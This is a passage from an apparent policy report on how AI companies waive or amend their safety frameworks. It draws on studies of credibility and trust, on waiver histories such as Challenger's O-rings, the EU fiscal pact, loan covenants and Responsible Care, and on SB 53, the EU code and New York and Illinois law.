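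Besides approval, Levy and colleagues measured expectations by asking whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. An unexplained reversal increased the share who thought this unlikely by more than 30 percentage points, whether the president had abandoned a threat or broken a promise to stay out. New information restored this confidence less than it restored approval, and it helped only modestly after a broken promise. People can therefore accept that a leader was right to change course and still expect others to trust that leader's next promise less.

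Levy and colleagues warn that these follow-up answers are only a first attempt, because respondents may have understood the questions differently. Their sample was also younger and better educated than the country overall. But the same split between approval and credibility appeared in the reactions to version 3.0, where Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's honesty but still thought its future commitments were worth less.

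The experiment also bears on how people treat an unexplained exception. Many respondents allowed that a president who gave no reason might still have had a good one, whereas a perfectly suspicious observer would assume that a leader with a good reason would have given it. When the president broke a promise to stay out and gave no reason, respondents were 8 points more likely to suppose that new information had prompted the decision than when the president abandoned a threat. Levy and colleagues think this may partly explain why the penalty for the broken promise was smaller.

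Keeping a commitment can also hurt whoever made it, and a comparison of two peaceful outcomes leaves this out. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) compared the approval a president loses by backing down from a threat with the approval lost by carrying it out and fighting a successful or unsuccessful war. An AI company faces a similar choice when its rule calls for a pause, since investors and customers may punish it for pausing.

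### Lies and bad behaviour in a trust game

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) used real money, so participants had something at stake, unlike respondents to an opinion survey. In each round of its game, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner then decided how much to give back, so passing made sense only for someone who trusted the partner.

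The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, thought they were playing another student, but the researchers had fixed the partner's moves. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a false message, such as a promise to return $12, and the other half received no message. Before the third round, some participants in each half received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time from then on, or both.

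The lies worked at first. Among participants who got no later apology or promise, those who had been lied to were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in the second round. By the sixth round, after three fair returns, they were 36 points less likely to. The game ended after seven rounds, but the researchers' statistical model projects that in the long run about 89 percent of people would pass to a partner who had behaved badly without lying, and about 52 percent to one who had lied.

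The promise to behave better raised passing by 58 points in the third round when there had been no previous lie, but by only about 7 after the lies. Even where the promise worked, its effect on passing disappeared over time, because the partner's fair conduct was enough to restore trust without it. The apology made little difference either way, though it was short and offered no explanation or compensation.

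Averaged over all the groups, a partner who lied would also have earned less over six rounds than one who didn't, about $40 compared with $43. The liar would have earned more in the first two rounds ($12.10 a round compared with $8.53) but less in the next four ($3.95 a round compared with $6.48).

These results suggest that people recover from bad treatment more easily than from deception, but the experiment did not compare an openly broken promise with a secretly broken one. The partner who "behaved badly without lying" had promised nothing, while the other made promises that were false from the start. A company that sincerely adopts a rule and abandons it two years later fits neither case, so the findings can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's revisions did lasting harm to trust.

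The design also made trust easier to rebuild than it often is outside an experiment. Even when participants kept their money, they learned what the partner would have returned, so those who had stopped trusting the partner still saw the good behaviour. A researcher who refuses to work with an AI company after it breaks a promise may never learn that it kept later ones.

Schweitzer and colleagues suspected that a second betrayal, after a period of good conduct, might do far more harm than the first, but they left the question open. The Bayesian example suggested the opposite, but the company in it had no chance to rebuild trust between betrayals. A company that regains trust has more of it to lose, and people may also resent being fooled twice, which the formula doesn't account for.

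### Lateness that outlasted a fine

Surveys and trust games measure what people think of a rule-breaker. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), a draft of an article published in 2000, examines how a rule change affected the people who had to follow the rules. At the Israeli day-care centres in the study, a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then had some centres fine late parents for twelve weeks.

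According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary, *A Fine Is A Price*, the study covered ten private centres in Haifa, six of which imposed the fine. Lateness rose at those six and stayed at the higher level after they withdrew the fine.

The usual explanation is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy, so they no longer felt that they were imposing on a teacher by coming late, and removing the fine didn't bring back that sense of obligation. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call this explanation intuitively powerful. Parents may also have learned from the size of the fine that nothing worse was likely to happen to them.

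A French city got the opposite result after a year of fining late parents. It had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified it by the burden on staff, not the expense. The fines rose with the length of the delay and with the parents' income, and the city could exclude persistently late families. So a penalty does not always lead people to think they can pay to break a rule. The differences in the French scheme, particularly the explanation and the threat of exclusion, may have kept parents from seeing lateness as a service they could buy.

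The same could happen inside an AI company. If managers can skip a safety test by filing a short public notice, they may come to think that filing the notice entitles them to skip the test. In the trade models described earlier, a penalty limits exceptions, but the Haifa parents responded to one by being late more often, so a small penalty may be worse than none. Managers may also keep skipping tests after the company restores the original rule.

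Still, the analogy is loose. The day-care centres changed the consequences of lateness for everybody, whereas a waiver applies to one case. Safety staff are also professionals whose employer can discipline them, and some joined the company because they care about the rule.

### Explained and concealed revisions

Together, the surveys suggest that companies should explain a revision, and that the explanation will help their popularity more than the credibility of their next promise. But the researchers told respondents as a fact that the president had received new information, whereas people reading a company's announcement have to judge whether the stated reason is true and whether it actually motivated the revision.

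The excuse in the survey also relied on information that was new to the president. Part of Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 did too, since nobody in 2023 could have known how ambiguous the company's biological tests would be. Competitive pressure is a weaker excuse, because Hermle and Leicht had foreseen it almost two years earlier. An observer might reasonably forgive a company for responding to new information but still think less of it for failing to anticipate an obvious problem.

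Evidence on concealed revisions is thinner. The lies in the trust game were deliberate, while a silent change may not be meant to deceive, and participants found out about the lies within minutes. Neither that game nor the surveys tested how people react when they discover an old change that the company never mentioned, even though theory predicts an especially sharp fall in trust in that case. The trust game supports the narrower point that new promises do little to reassure people who think the last ones were dishonest. Habryka's objection to the word "committed" looks like an example.

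### From voters and students to regulators and rivals

Regulators and rival companies are likely to react differently from the people in these studies. A voter in a survey reads a few sentences about an imaginary president and has no other information. A regulator may be able to demand documents, question staff and impose penalties, so it has less need to rely on a company's reputation. It may also treat a broken promise as a reason to regulate, without forming a view on whether the company will keep the next one.

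A rival also has different interests from voters, who may dislike inconsistency for its own sake. The rival mainly wants to know whether the other company will slow down. If it concludes from a revision that the other company won't, it may speed up, even if it considers the revision honest. It also learns about the other company from products and recruits, not only from published policies.

Specialists disagree about whether past conduct shapes expectations even in relations between countries, where they have far more history to study. In the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, the researcher Schwartz describes a sceptical school that thinks past conduct predicts little because each conflict is different. Drawing on statistics, historical cases, and experiments in the United States and Britain, Schwartz concluded that reputation does matter, but that fighting to protect it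 can backfire. By analogy, a company that kept an obsolete safety rule only to look reliable might gain trust but reduce safety.

The reaction can also depend on how other parties respond. *Untying Hands* (2022) reports experiments in which a leader who backed down faced less public disapproval, and seemed to suffer less reputational damage, when the opponent made a counterthreat, offered reassurance or appealed to shared norms. Similarly, a regulator might soften the reaction to a company's revision by publicly calling it reasonable, and a rival could make the revision look normal by copying it.

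Harsh reactions may discourage companies from making promises as well as from breaking them, just as presidents who fear a penalty avoid making threats. Mowshowitz noticed this in Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0. Karnofsky argued that outsiders' habit of reading the policy as a set of hard commitments was a further reason to remove those commitments. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because the prospect of people getting angry was what had made the commitments worth something.

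## Studies of waivers in other rule systems

AI companies have had safety frameworks only since 2023, so nobody has followed the effects of a waiver for long, but older rule systems have longer records. NASA kept flying the space shuttle with a known fault in its booster seals, European governments excused each other from limits on borrowing, banks routinely forgive companies that break the terms of a loan, and the American chemical industry ran a safety programme for years without penalties. Exceptions seem to have weakened the rule in some of these cases and strengthened it in others.

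### The shuttle's booster seals

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, each built in sections. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 a joint on Challenger's right booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Engineers first found hot-gas damage to the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. NASA had not expected gas to reach the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. They calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, a ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring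 held, although gas had eroded it too.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a "launch constraint" on all later flights. He then waived it for the next six. He told the commission that he had also waived it for Challenger, but the commission found no record of this. Five days before the launch, somebody had marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system. Thiokol had asked for the closure in December, although it was still looking for a repair. The commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had requested the closure, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake.

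The waivers placed few demands on the project. Mulloy had to go over the latest damage at a review before each flight, and NASA tested the affected joints for leaks at a higher pressure. The test may have made things worse, because the pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Gas reached or damaged the rings in these joints on 56 percent of flights after tests at the previous pressure, and on 88 percent after tests at the new one.

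The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. They also did not know that, the night before, Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching in such cold weather and Thiokol's managers had overruled them.

The waivers did not lead directly to the accident, because the constraint concerned the booster's nozzle joint and Challenger failed at a joint between two sections of the casing. Marshall had recorded no constraint for that joint. But enforcing the nozzle constraint would have grounded the whole shuttle. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, also pointed out that once the erosion forecast had failed for one kind of joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other.

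### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct but came to a different explanation. The presidential commission had taken the word "waiver" to mean that Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, ignored the rule. After more than a year of work, Vaughan discovered that a waiver at NASA was a formal document, signed after an extra review (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

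Vaughan reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Engineers repeatedly found damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When they first accepted damage, they set a numerical standard, which "became a precedent for future decisions" once the next flight had succeeded. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, because people came to see as normal what they had once seen as a departure from the design.

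In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan gives three reasons why it continued. The engineers closest to the boosters had come to share the belief that the design was safe enough. Cost and schedule pressure affected which decisions they considered sensible, so no one had to order them to take risks. The structural secrecy mentioned earlier kept people elsewhere in NASA from noticing the pattern.

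The commission's documents contain an unusually direct example of one acceptance supporting another. In January 1985 the shuttle flew in the coldest weather so far, and four joints had problems. The 18-page analysis included a warning that low temperatures made leaks more likely. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review in February, it had been cut to a single page, which described the risk as acceptable and cited the review of a flight ten months earlier. The page did not mention temperature, the one important new fact. Citing the earlier decision saved the reviewers from arguing the question again.

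Vaughan's further claim, that the managers broke no rules, is more doubtful. In a 1997 review of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins found her argument that there was no deliberate wrongdoing mostly persuasive, but thought it relied too often on insisting that people followed procedure, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven".

The commission's evidence supports that criticism. A 1980 Marshall letter required a constraint to stand until the problem was solved or there was good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy took the constraint to mean that he had to check whether new damage was within past experience, a much easier condition to meet. In this report's terms, he reinterpreted the rule as well as waiving it. NASA's procedures also required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but nobody did.

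It is also uncertain how many people had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of a "catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was a routine category in NASA's paperwork, so the word alarmed colleagues less than it alarms readers today. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not routine wording. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, testified that he had wanted the company to stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, but had not told "the right people". Meiksins noted that Vaughan had relatively little evidence from inside Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than the records suggest.

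The case shows in detail how the process worked, but it is weak evidence that earlier waivers caused later ones, because there is no comparable program without waivers. NASA was also under pressure throughout the period to reach 24 flights a year, which could also have led to the repeated waivers. Later events suggest that the problem went beyond one chain of decisions. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission before Columbia broke up in 2003, and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk without a proper analysis. The O-ring waivers are very unlikely to have been a precedent for accepting the foam strikes, especially after Challenger had discredited them, so NASA's habits and pressures are a more likely explanation for the repetition.

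### The Stability and Growth Pact

Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, a government should keep its budget deficit below 3 percent of GDP and its debt below 60 percent, or bring the debt down towards that level. The European Commission monitors the figures and recommends action, but national finance ministers, meeting as the Council, make the main decisions. A euro area country that persistently runs an excessive deficit can be fined.

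By November 2003 France and Germany had broken the deficit limit, and the Commission recommended moving their cases to the last stage before sanctions. The recommendation did not get enough votes from the ministers. A government could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. The Council suspended both procedures "for the time being", in return for promises to bring the deficits below 3 percent by 2005.

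The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Council* that the Council could not create a suspension outside the treaty's procedure. The court annulled that part of the Council's decision but did not require the ministers to adopt the Commission's recommendations, so no one was punished. In March 2005 the governments agreed to amend the pact, giving countries more time to correct a deficit and widening the circumstances that could excuse one.

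This sequence looks like a precedent effect, in which a waiver turned into a permanent loosening, but the waiver and the amendment may both have come from the same dissatisfaction with the pact. Many people had wanted a looser pact before 2003. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called its rules "stupid" in 2002, and economists had criticised them for forcing governments to cut spending in recessions. Still, the waiver hastened the reform, because it left the governments with a text that they had publicly declined to apply.

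The two countries' compliance didn't simply keep getting worse afterward, either. Germany missed the 2005 deadline, but both deficits were below 3 percent in 2006, and the Council closed both cases in 2007. Economic growth helped, so this doesn't prove that leniency worked, but neither country treated it as permission to ignore the limit indefinitely.

After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU made fines harder for governments to block. The first serious test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The rules called for fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP. The Commission, which had opposed the 2003 waiver, recommended cancelling the fines, and the Council agreed. Both countries got new deadlines. Portugal brought its deficit below 3 percent that year, and Spain did so in 2018.

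No country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit, and the 2016 decision made the threat even less credible. A government could reasonably expect to have to negotiate and make some cuts, but not to pay a fine. The procedure still had some force because Spain and Portugal remained under supervision.

Testing whether governments complied less after 2003 requires a measure that doesn't depend on what the Council excused. Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, built one for the European Fiscal Board, an independent advisory body. They ignored the legal exceptions and checked only whether each country's figures met the pact's four main rules, on the deficit, debt, spending and the underlying budget balance, so the suspension did not improve the scores of France and Germany. On average across countries, years and rules, governments complied in just over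 half of cases.

Compliance also rose and fell with the economy, and the differences between countries were large and lasting. Both patterns make it difficult to isolate the effect of the 2003 waiver. Comparing the years just before the waiver with the recovery that followed might suggest that it improved discipline, while a comparison with the years after the 2008 financial crisis would suggest the opposite. The lasting national differences suggest that each government's own habits matter a great deal. The waiver may also have had an effect, but these differences make it unlikely that it led every government to disregard the rules.

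Amendments cause a different problem for measurement. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, which now runs to 2025, applies the rules in force each year, and the debt rule became easier for some countries in 2025. Until 2024, a country with debt of 110 percent of GDP had to reduce the part above 60 percent by a twentieth a year, or 2.5 percentage points. Since 2025, it has had to reduce its debt by only 1 point a year. If it reduces its debt by 1.5 points every year, it fails the old rule and passes the new one without changing anything. An AI company's record can likewise improve if the company rewrites a promise it had been failing to keep.

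In October 2025, the European Fiscal Board said that the Commission had relaxed its supervision in 2024 while the new rules were coming in, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*. In March 2026, Agence Europe reported, the board complained that the Commission was applying the new rules too mechanically and paying too little attention to the wider economy. In *The implementation of the revamped European fiscal rules*, Gordo says that part of the difficulty is the limited role that the new system gives to independent budget watchdogs.

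### Loan covenants

When a company borrows from a bank, it usually promises more than repayment. For example, it may promise to keep its net worth above a set level, or its short-term assets above a set multiple of its short-term debts. These promises are called covenants. If the company breaks one, the bank can demand all its money back at once, even if the company has never missed a payment. The bank usually waives that right, but it can ask for something in return.

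Borrowers often break loan covenants. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, found violations in about 30 percent of the private loans they studied, often at companies that were not in financial trouble. They concluded that banks deliberately set covenants tightly, as trip wires. A violation prompts the bank to re-examine the borrower, so frequent violations don't mean that the system has broken down.

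Dichev and Skinner also found unusually few companies just below the required level and unusually many at or just above it. Managers evidently make an effort to avoid violations, either by changing the business itself or by using favourable accounting. They would have no reason to do this if they expected a free waiver.

In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) compared companies that had narrowly broken a loan covenant with companies that had narrowly kept one. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so the violation probably caused any sudden difference between them. Investment in buildings and equipment fell by about 13 percent after a violation. The fall was concentrated among companies whose banks had most reason to worry about what managers might do with the money.

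*Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) found a similar change in borrowing. More than a quarter of the listed American companies in the study reported violating a loan covenant between 1996 and 2005. Lenders responded by raising interest rates and reducing the credit available, and those companies' net borrowing fell sharply and stayed low. Few of them switched lenders, despite the worse terms.

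This is much better evidence of cause than the history of NASA or the pact, because it covers thousands of loans and compares similar companies. But the comparison works best if managers cannot choose which side of the line they end up on, and Dichev and Skinner's results suggest that some can. The studies also measure the combined effect of a violation and the lender's whole response to it, not the effect of the waiver alone. Lower investment is not always good, since a nervous bank may stop a useful project.

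Even so, the loans show that an organisation can regularly forgive violations without making its rules meaningless. A borrower that breaks a covenant learns that the bank probably won't call in the loan, but also that it will face higher costs and tighter restrictions over the next year. These consequences seem to work like the penalty for using an escape clause in the trade models described earlier, which sustains the agreement. The borrower also knows that the bank can still demand repayment while they negotiate.

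### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles AI safety frameworks more closely than a loan does, because the industry wrote its own rules under public pressure. The main American trade association introduced it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress, and for many years the programme had no outside certification or explicit sanctions.

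Companies did not need a formal waiver under this system because a member that fell short could report slow progress and remain a member without penalty.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that, without explicit sanctions, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

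Companies with serious pollution problems had more reason to join the programme, so simply comparing members with non-members might mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a statistical method intended to allow for this. They studied more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants owned by non-members. The method depends on assumptions about why companies joined, so the exact figure is less certain than the general finding that membership did not reduce pollution.

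The same two economists got a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership made an accident at a plant about 69 percent less likely. An effect that large calls for some caution, but the contrast with pollution makes sense. An explosion destroys the company's own property and stops its production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people nearby. Companies may be more likely to keep a voluntary promise when breaking it would hurt them than when it would mainly hurt others. If AI companies behave similarly, they will be more reliable about protecting their model weights from thieves than about delaying a profitable model whose dangers fall on the public.

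In the 2000s the trade association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, so a company could no longer rely entirely on its own assessment. Certification confirms that a company has procedures for setting goals and checking progress, but not that its pollution is falling. Both pollution studies show that the old programme was weak, but they use data from before the requirement took effect, so they can't show whether certification fixed the problem.

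None of these studies followed what happened after a particular exception. They are evidence that promises without consequences can stay weak for years, but not that the first broken promise weakened the rest, since many members may never have intended to do much.

### Who grants the waiver, and what it costs

Four features help explain why waivers had such different results in these cases: whether the waiver comes from someone independent of the person who wants it, whether that person must give something up to get it, whether it leaves a record that others can see, and whether it expires unless someone renews it.

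| Case | Granted independently | Costly | Recorded | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle launch constraint, 1985 | No, by the booster project's own manager | Barely, an extra review | Yes, but senior officials did not know | Yes, after each flight |
| Stability and Growth Pact, 2003 | Partly, by other governments | Barely, promises of later cuts | Yes, in public | No fixed date |
| Stability and Growth Pact, 2016 | Partly, by the Commission and other governments | Barely, continued supervision but no fine | Yes, in public | Yes, with new deadlines |
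| Loan covenants | Yes, by the lender | Usually, through higher interest or less credit | Yes, in writing | Often |
| Responsible Care before certification | No, members assessed themselves | No | Not as a waiver | No |
| AI safety frameworks | Rarely | Barely | Sometimes | Rarely |

A record and an expiry date were not adequate safeguards at NASA. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered one flight, so he had to reconsider the problem every few weeks. But he was reviewing his own decision, renewing a waiver took almost no effort, and his superiors never saw the record. Repeated review may even have made him more confident, because each successful flight seemed to confirm that he had been right.

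Independence is also a matter of degree. The ministers who excused France and Germany were judging other governments, but their own might need the same favour later. A bank has no such reason to be lenient, and it loses money if it is too lenient. It can also act on its own judgement. The Commission was fairly independent in 2003 and wanted to enforce the pact, but could not do so without the ministers.

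Loans combine all four features, and they are the only case here in which regular waivers clearly went together with discipline. Four cases can't show whether this is due to independence and cost, which were missing or weak in the other cases, especially as loans also differ from the others in many other ways. For example, a borrower has signed a contract with a lender who can sue.

Most AI safety frameworks let the company decide whether to waive its own commitments. Anthropic comes closer to independent approval when it relies heavily on the small-share argument, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then agree. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to gain from a launch than the managers, but the policy does not require their approval for other kinds of exception. The outside organisations now assessing Anthropic and OpenAI can criticise a waiver but cannot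 refuse one.

The penalty is mostly publicity, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have to disclose when they rely on a rival's conduct. Neither company has to accept anything comparable to a bank's higher interest rate, such as a fixed delay or an additional safeguard on the next model. Publicity can still hurt a company, but it does little to change the opinion of critics who already expect the worst.

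Records of waivers have improved but are uneven. Anthropic has to disclose noteworthy departures in its Risk Reports. OpenAI disclosed its narrow reading of the misalignment rule, but did not say whether its partial halt on Astra was an exception. An outsider counting each company's waivers would have to search reports, system cards and news stories, and would probably miss some.

Expiry is the least developed of the four. Neither OpenAI's competitor clause nor Anthropic's appendix on competitors sets a date by which the company must restore its safeguards. In 2025 the EU let a group of countries exceed their spending limits for defence, but it capped the extra spending at 1.5 percent of GDP and limited the exception to four years. Anthropic's Risk Reports give it a regular occasion to reconsider a departure, but NASA had such an occasion before every flight, and Mulloy renewed the waiver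 each time.

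## Law and procedure: rules for changing a safety framework

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI company that breaks its own safety framework has risked a fine in California. The European Union also regulates these frameworks, and New York and Illinois will start in 2027. The American laws are much tougher on a company that ignores its framework than on one that rewrites it.

### California's SB 53

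The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and revisions of the framework itself. The law lets the company set the thresholds and decide how strong the safeguards must be, but the state can then enforce the commitments the company makes.

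The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define this term. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a single commitment, whereas the law refers to the framework as a whole. A company that dropped one promise out of seventy could therefore argue that the change was not material.

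The law also doesn't clearly require publication before a change takes effect. A company might change a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 5 March, and publish the text and its reasons on 31 March. The state could argue that the company had to follow the published version until it published a new one, but the wording allows either reading.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full by AGORA, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A company can be fined for failing to publish a required document, departing from its framework or making a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The maximum fine per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for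 the leading developers. The law does not specify whether releasing an untested model counts as one violation or as one for each day the model stays available.

### How a company can lawfully weaken a promise

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological weapons capability before release. The company changes "will test" to "may test". Within 30 days it publishes the new version, with a note explaining that its own testers have become more experienced and it wants more flexibility.

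The company has probably complied with SB 53. The law requires it to describe how it uses outside assessors, and saying it uses them "when we think it useful" does that. The company must also justify the change, but the law sets no standard for the justification. If the company had kept its old promise and skipped the test for even one model, it would have broken the law.

Under a law that penalises waivers but permits amendments, a company that wants to skip one test has a legal reason to amend the rule instead. The amendment is at least public, and some companies will prefer to run the test rather than explain why they no longer promise it. But an amendment affects every later model, while a waiver affects only one, so the law could turn small exceptions into permanent ones.

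### The EU's code of practice

Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must describe in its framework how it will make and confirm updates. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must also give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of confirming the update.

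The code requires a company to review its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company isn't following it. The review must cover every departure from the framework since the last review, with the reasons. If those departures suggest that more will follow, the company has to plan how to prevent them. This comes closer to a register of waivers than anything in California's law. But the code's provisions on these reviews don't require companies to publish them, so outsiders may learn little.

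The EU also limits how far a company can weaken its framework, which must remain "at least state-of-the-art". In the example above, the AI Office could object that leading practice still includes outside testing. If every developer dropped outside testing, that argument would be harder to make, though not impossible. METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), quotes the code's definition of state-of-the-art, which refers to the forefront of research and governance and goes "beyond best practice".

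The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Since then it has been able to request information, demand access to models and recall them. It is too early to know whether the Commission will treat a weakened safety commitment as a reason to act.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds little to California's rules on amending frameworks. Like California, New York will require large developers to follow their frameworks, review them yearly and publish material changes with a justification, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended bill sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50's summary (2026).

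New York's financial regulator could make a bigger difference. It will have broad power to write rules under the act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might define "material change" or require a fuller changelog, although a company could challenge a rule that went well beyond the act.

From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them.

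Audits should make waivers harder to hide. They will do less to expose amendments, because an auditor who reads only the current framework "inherits every silent change as the new baseline", as Zhu puts it. To check a whole year, the auditor would need every version of the framework in force that year and a reliable list of the differences between them.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring companies to produce that list. SB 53 requires a reason for a modification, and the EU code requires an account of how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy either with one sentence about a whole group of changes. Zhu's proposal would require it to list each material change separately, state whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, and let readers check the entry against the text. In the example above, the entry might say that "outside testing for biological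 weapons capability was previously required and is now optional, which makes the commitment weaker."

Zhu thinks a redline would automatically satisfy this duty, but that seems too generous, because the redline Zhu traced did not label two of its five material changes as stricter or looser. A list published alongside a redline would be better. Some entries would still be debatable, since 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments in the study made a promise stricter in one respect and looser in another.

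Companies have not become more open since SB 53 took effect. They failed to clearly announce 60 percent of material changes in the three revisions before 2026 for which Zhu could calculate a rate, and 67 percent in the five revisions after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and the two groups include different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their combined rate rose only from 61 to 63 percent. SB 53 also never required companies to publish a list of changes, so these numbers don't show that such a requirement would fail.

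Zhu identified 44 material changes in xAI's framework of June 2026 and found no published account of them. xAI may have given a justification that Zhu did not find, or it may believe that the changes were not a "material modification". If neither is true, it is hard to see how the company met the 30-day requirement.

### Approval and objections inside the company

Amendments usually need approval from a company's board or leadership. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

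In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust its powers over outside reviews of Risk Reports and promised it regular briefings, but did not give it a veto over amendments. The trust could ask for a review after a controversial change, but the new text would probably already be in force. Its strongest influence is still indirect, through the board members it elects.

Employees can object through other channels. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting non-compliance and preventing retaliation, adding more ways to report a suspected breach. It published the policy in March. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report violations anonymously, give those who report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. It also protects safety staff who report to the attorney general.

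A manager who secretly waives a rule is therefore more likely to be exposed than before. But an employee who thinks an amendment is a mistake usually has no violation to report, because the company is following the amended framework. The main exception is an employee with good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

### Separate documents for regulators

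Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second framework written with SB 53 in mind. It is unclear whether the law also requires them to follow their better-known voluntary policies. It defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that both documents count. The companies could reply that they wrote the second one specifically to comply with the law. OpenAI had not yet published its second framework when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so the question did not arise in the same way.

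A company can also change its legal document because it has changed its voluntary one. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI-accelerated research in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sixteen days later, it revised the same threshold in its Frontier Compliance Framework to align with the first revision, according to the framework's changelog. Keeping the two consistent is sensible, but it means a company can alter a duty the state might enforce by first amending a policy it controls entirely.

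In the compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog as well as the justification that California requires. However, readers can't check the changelog against earlier versions, because those have been withdrawn. The March 2026 entry lists revised risk tiers in all four risk categories but does not show whether they became stricter. When companies redact documents, SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted originals for five years, but it does not require them to leave old versions online, which would cost almost nothing.

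### Comment periods and delayed effect

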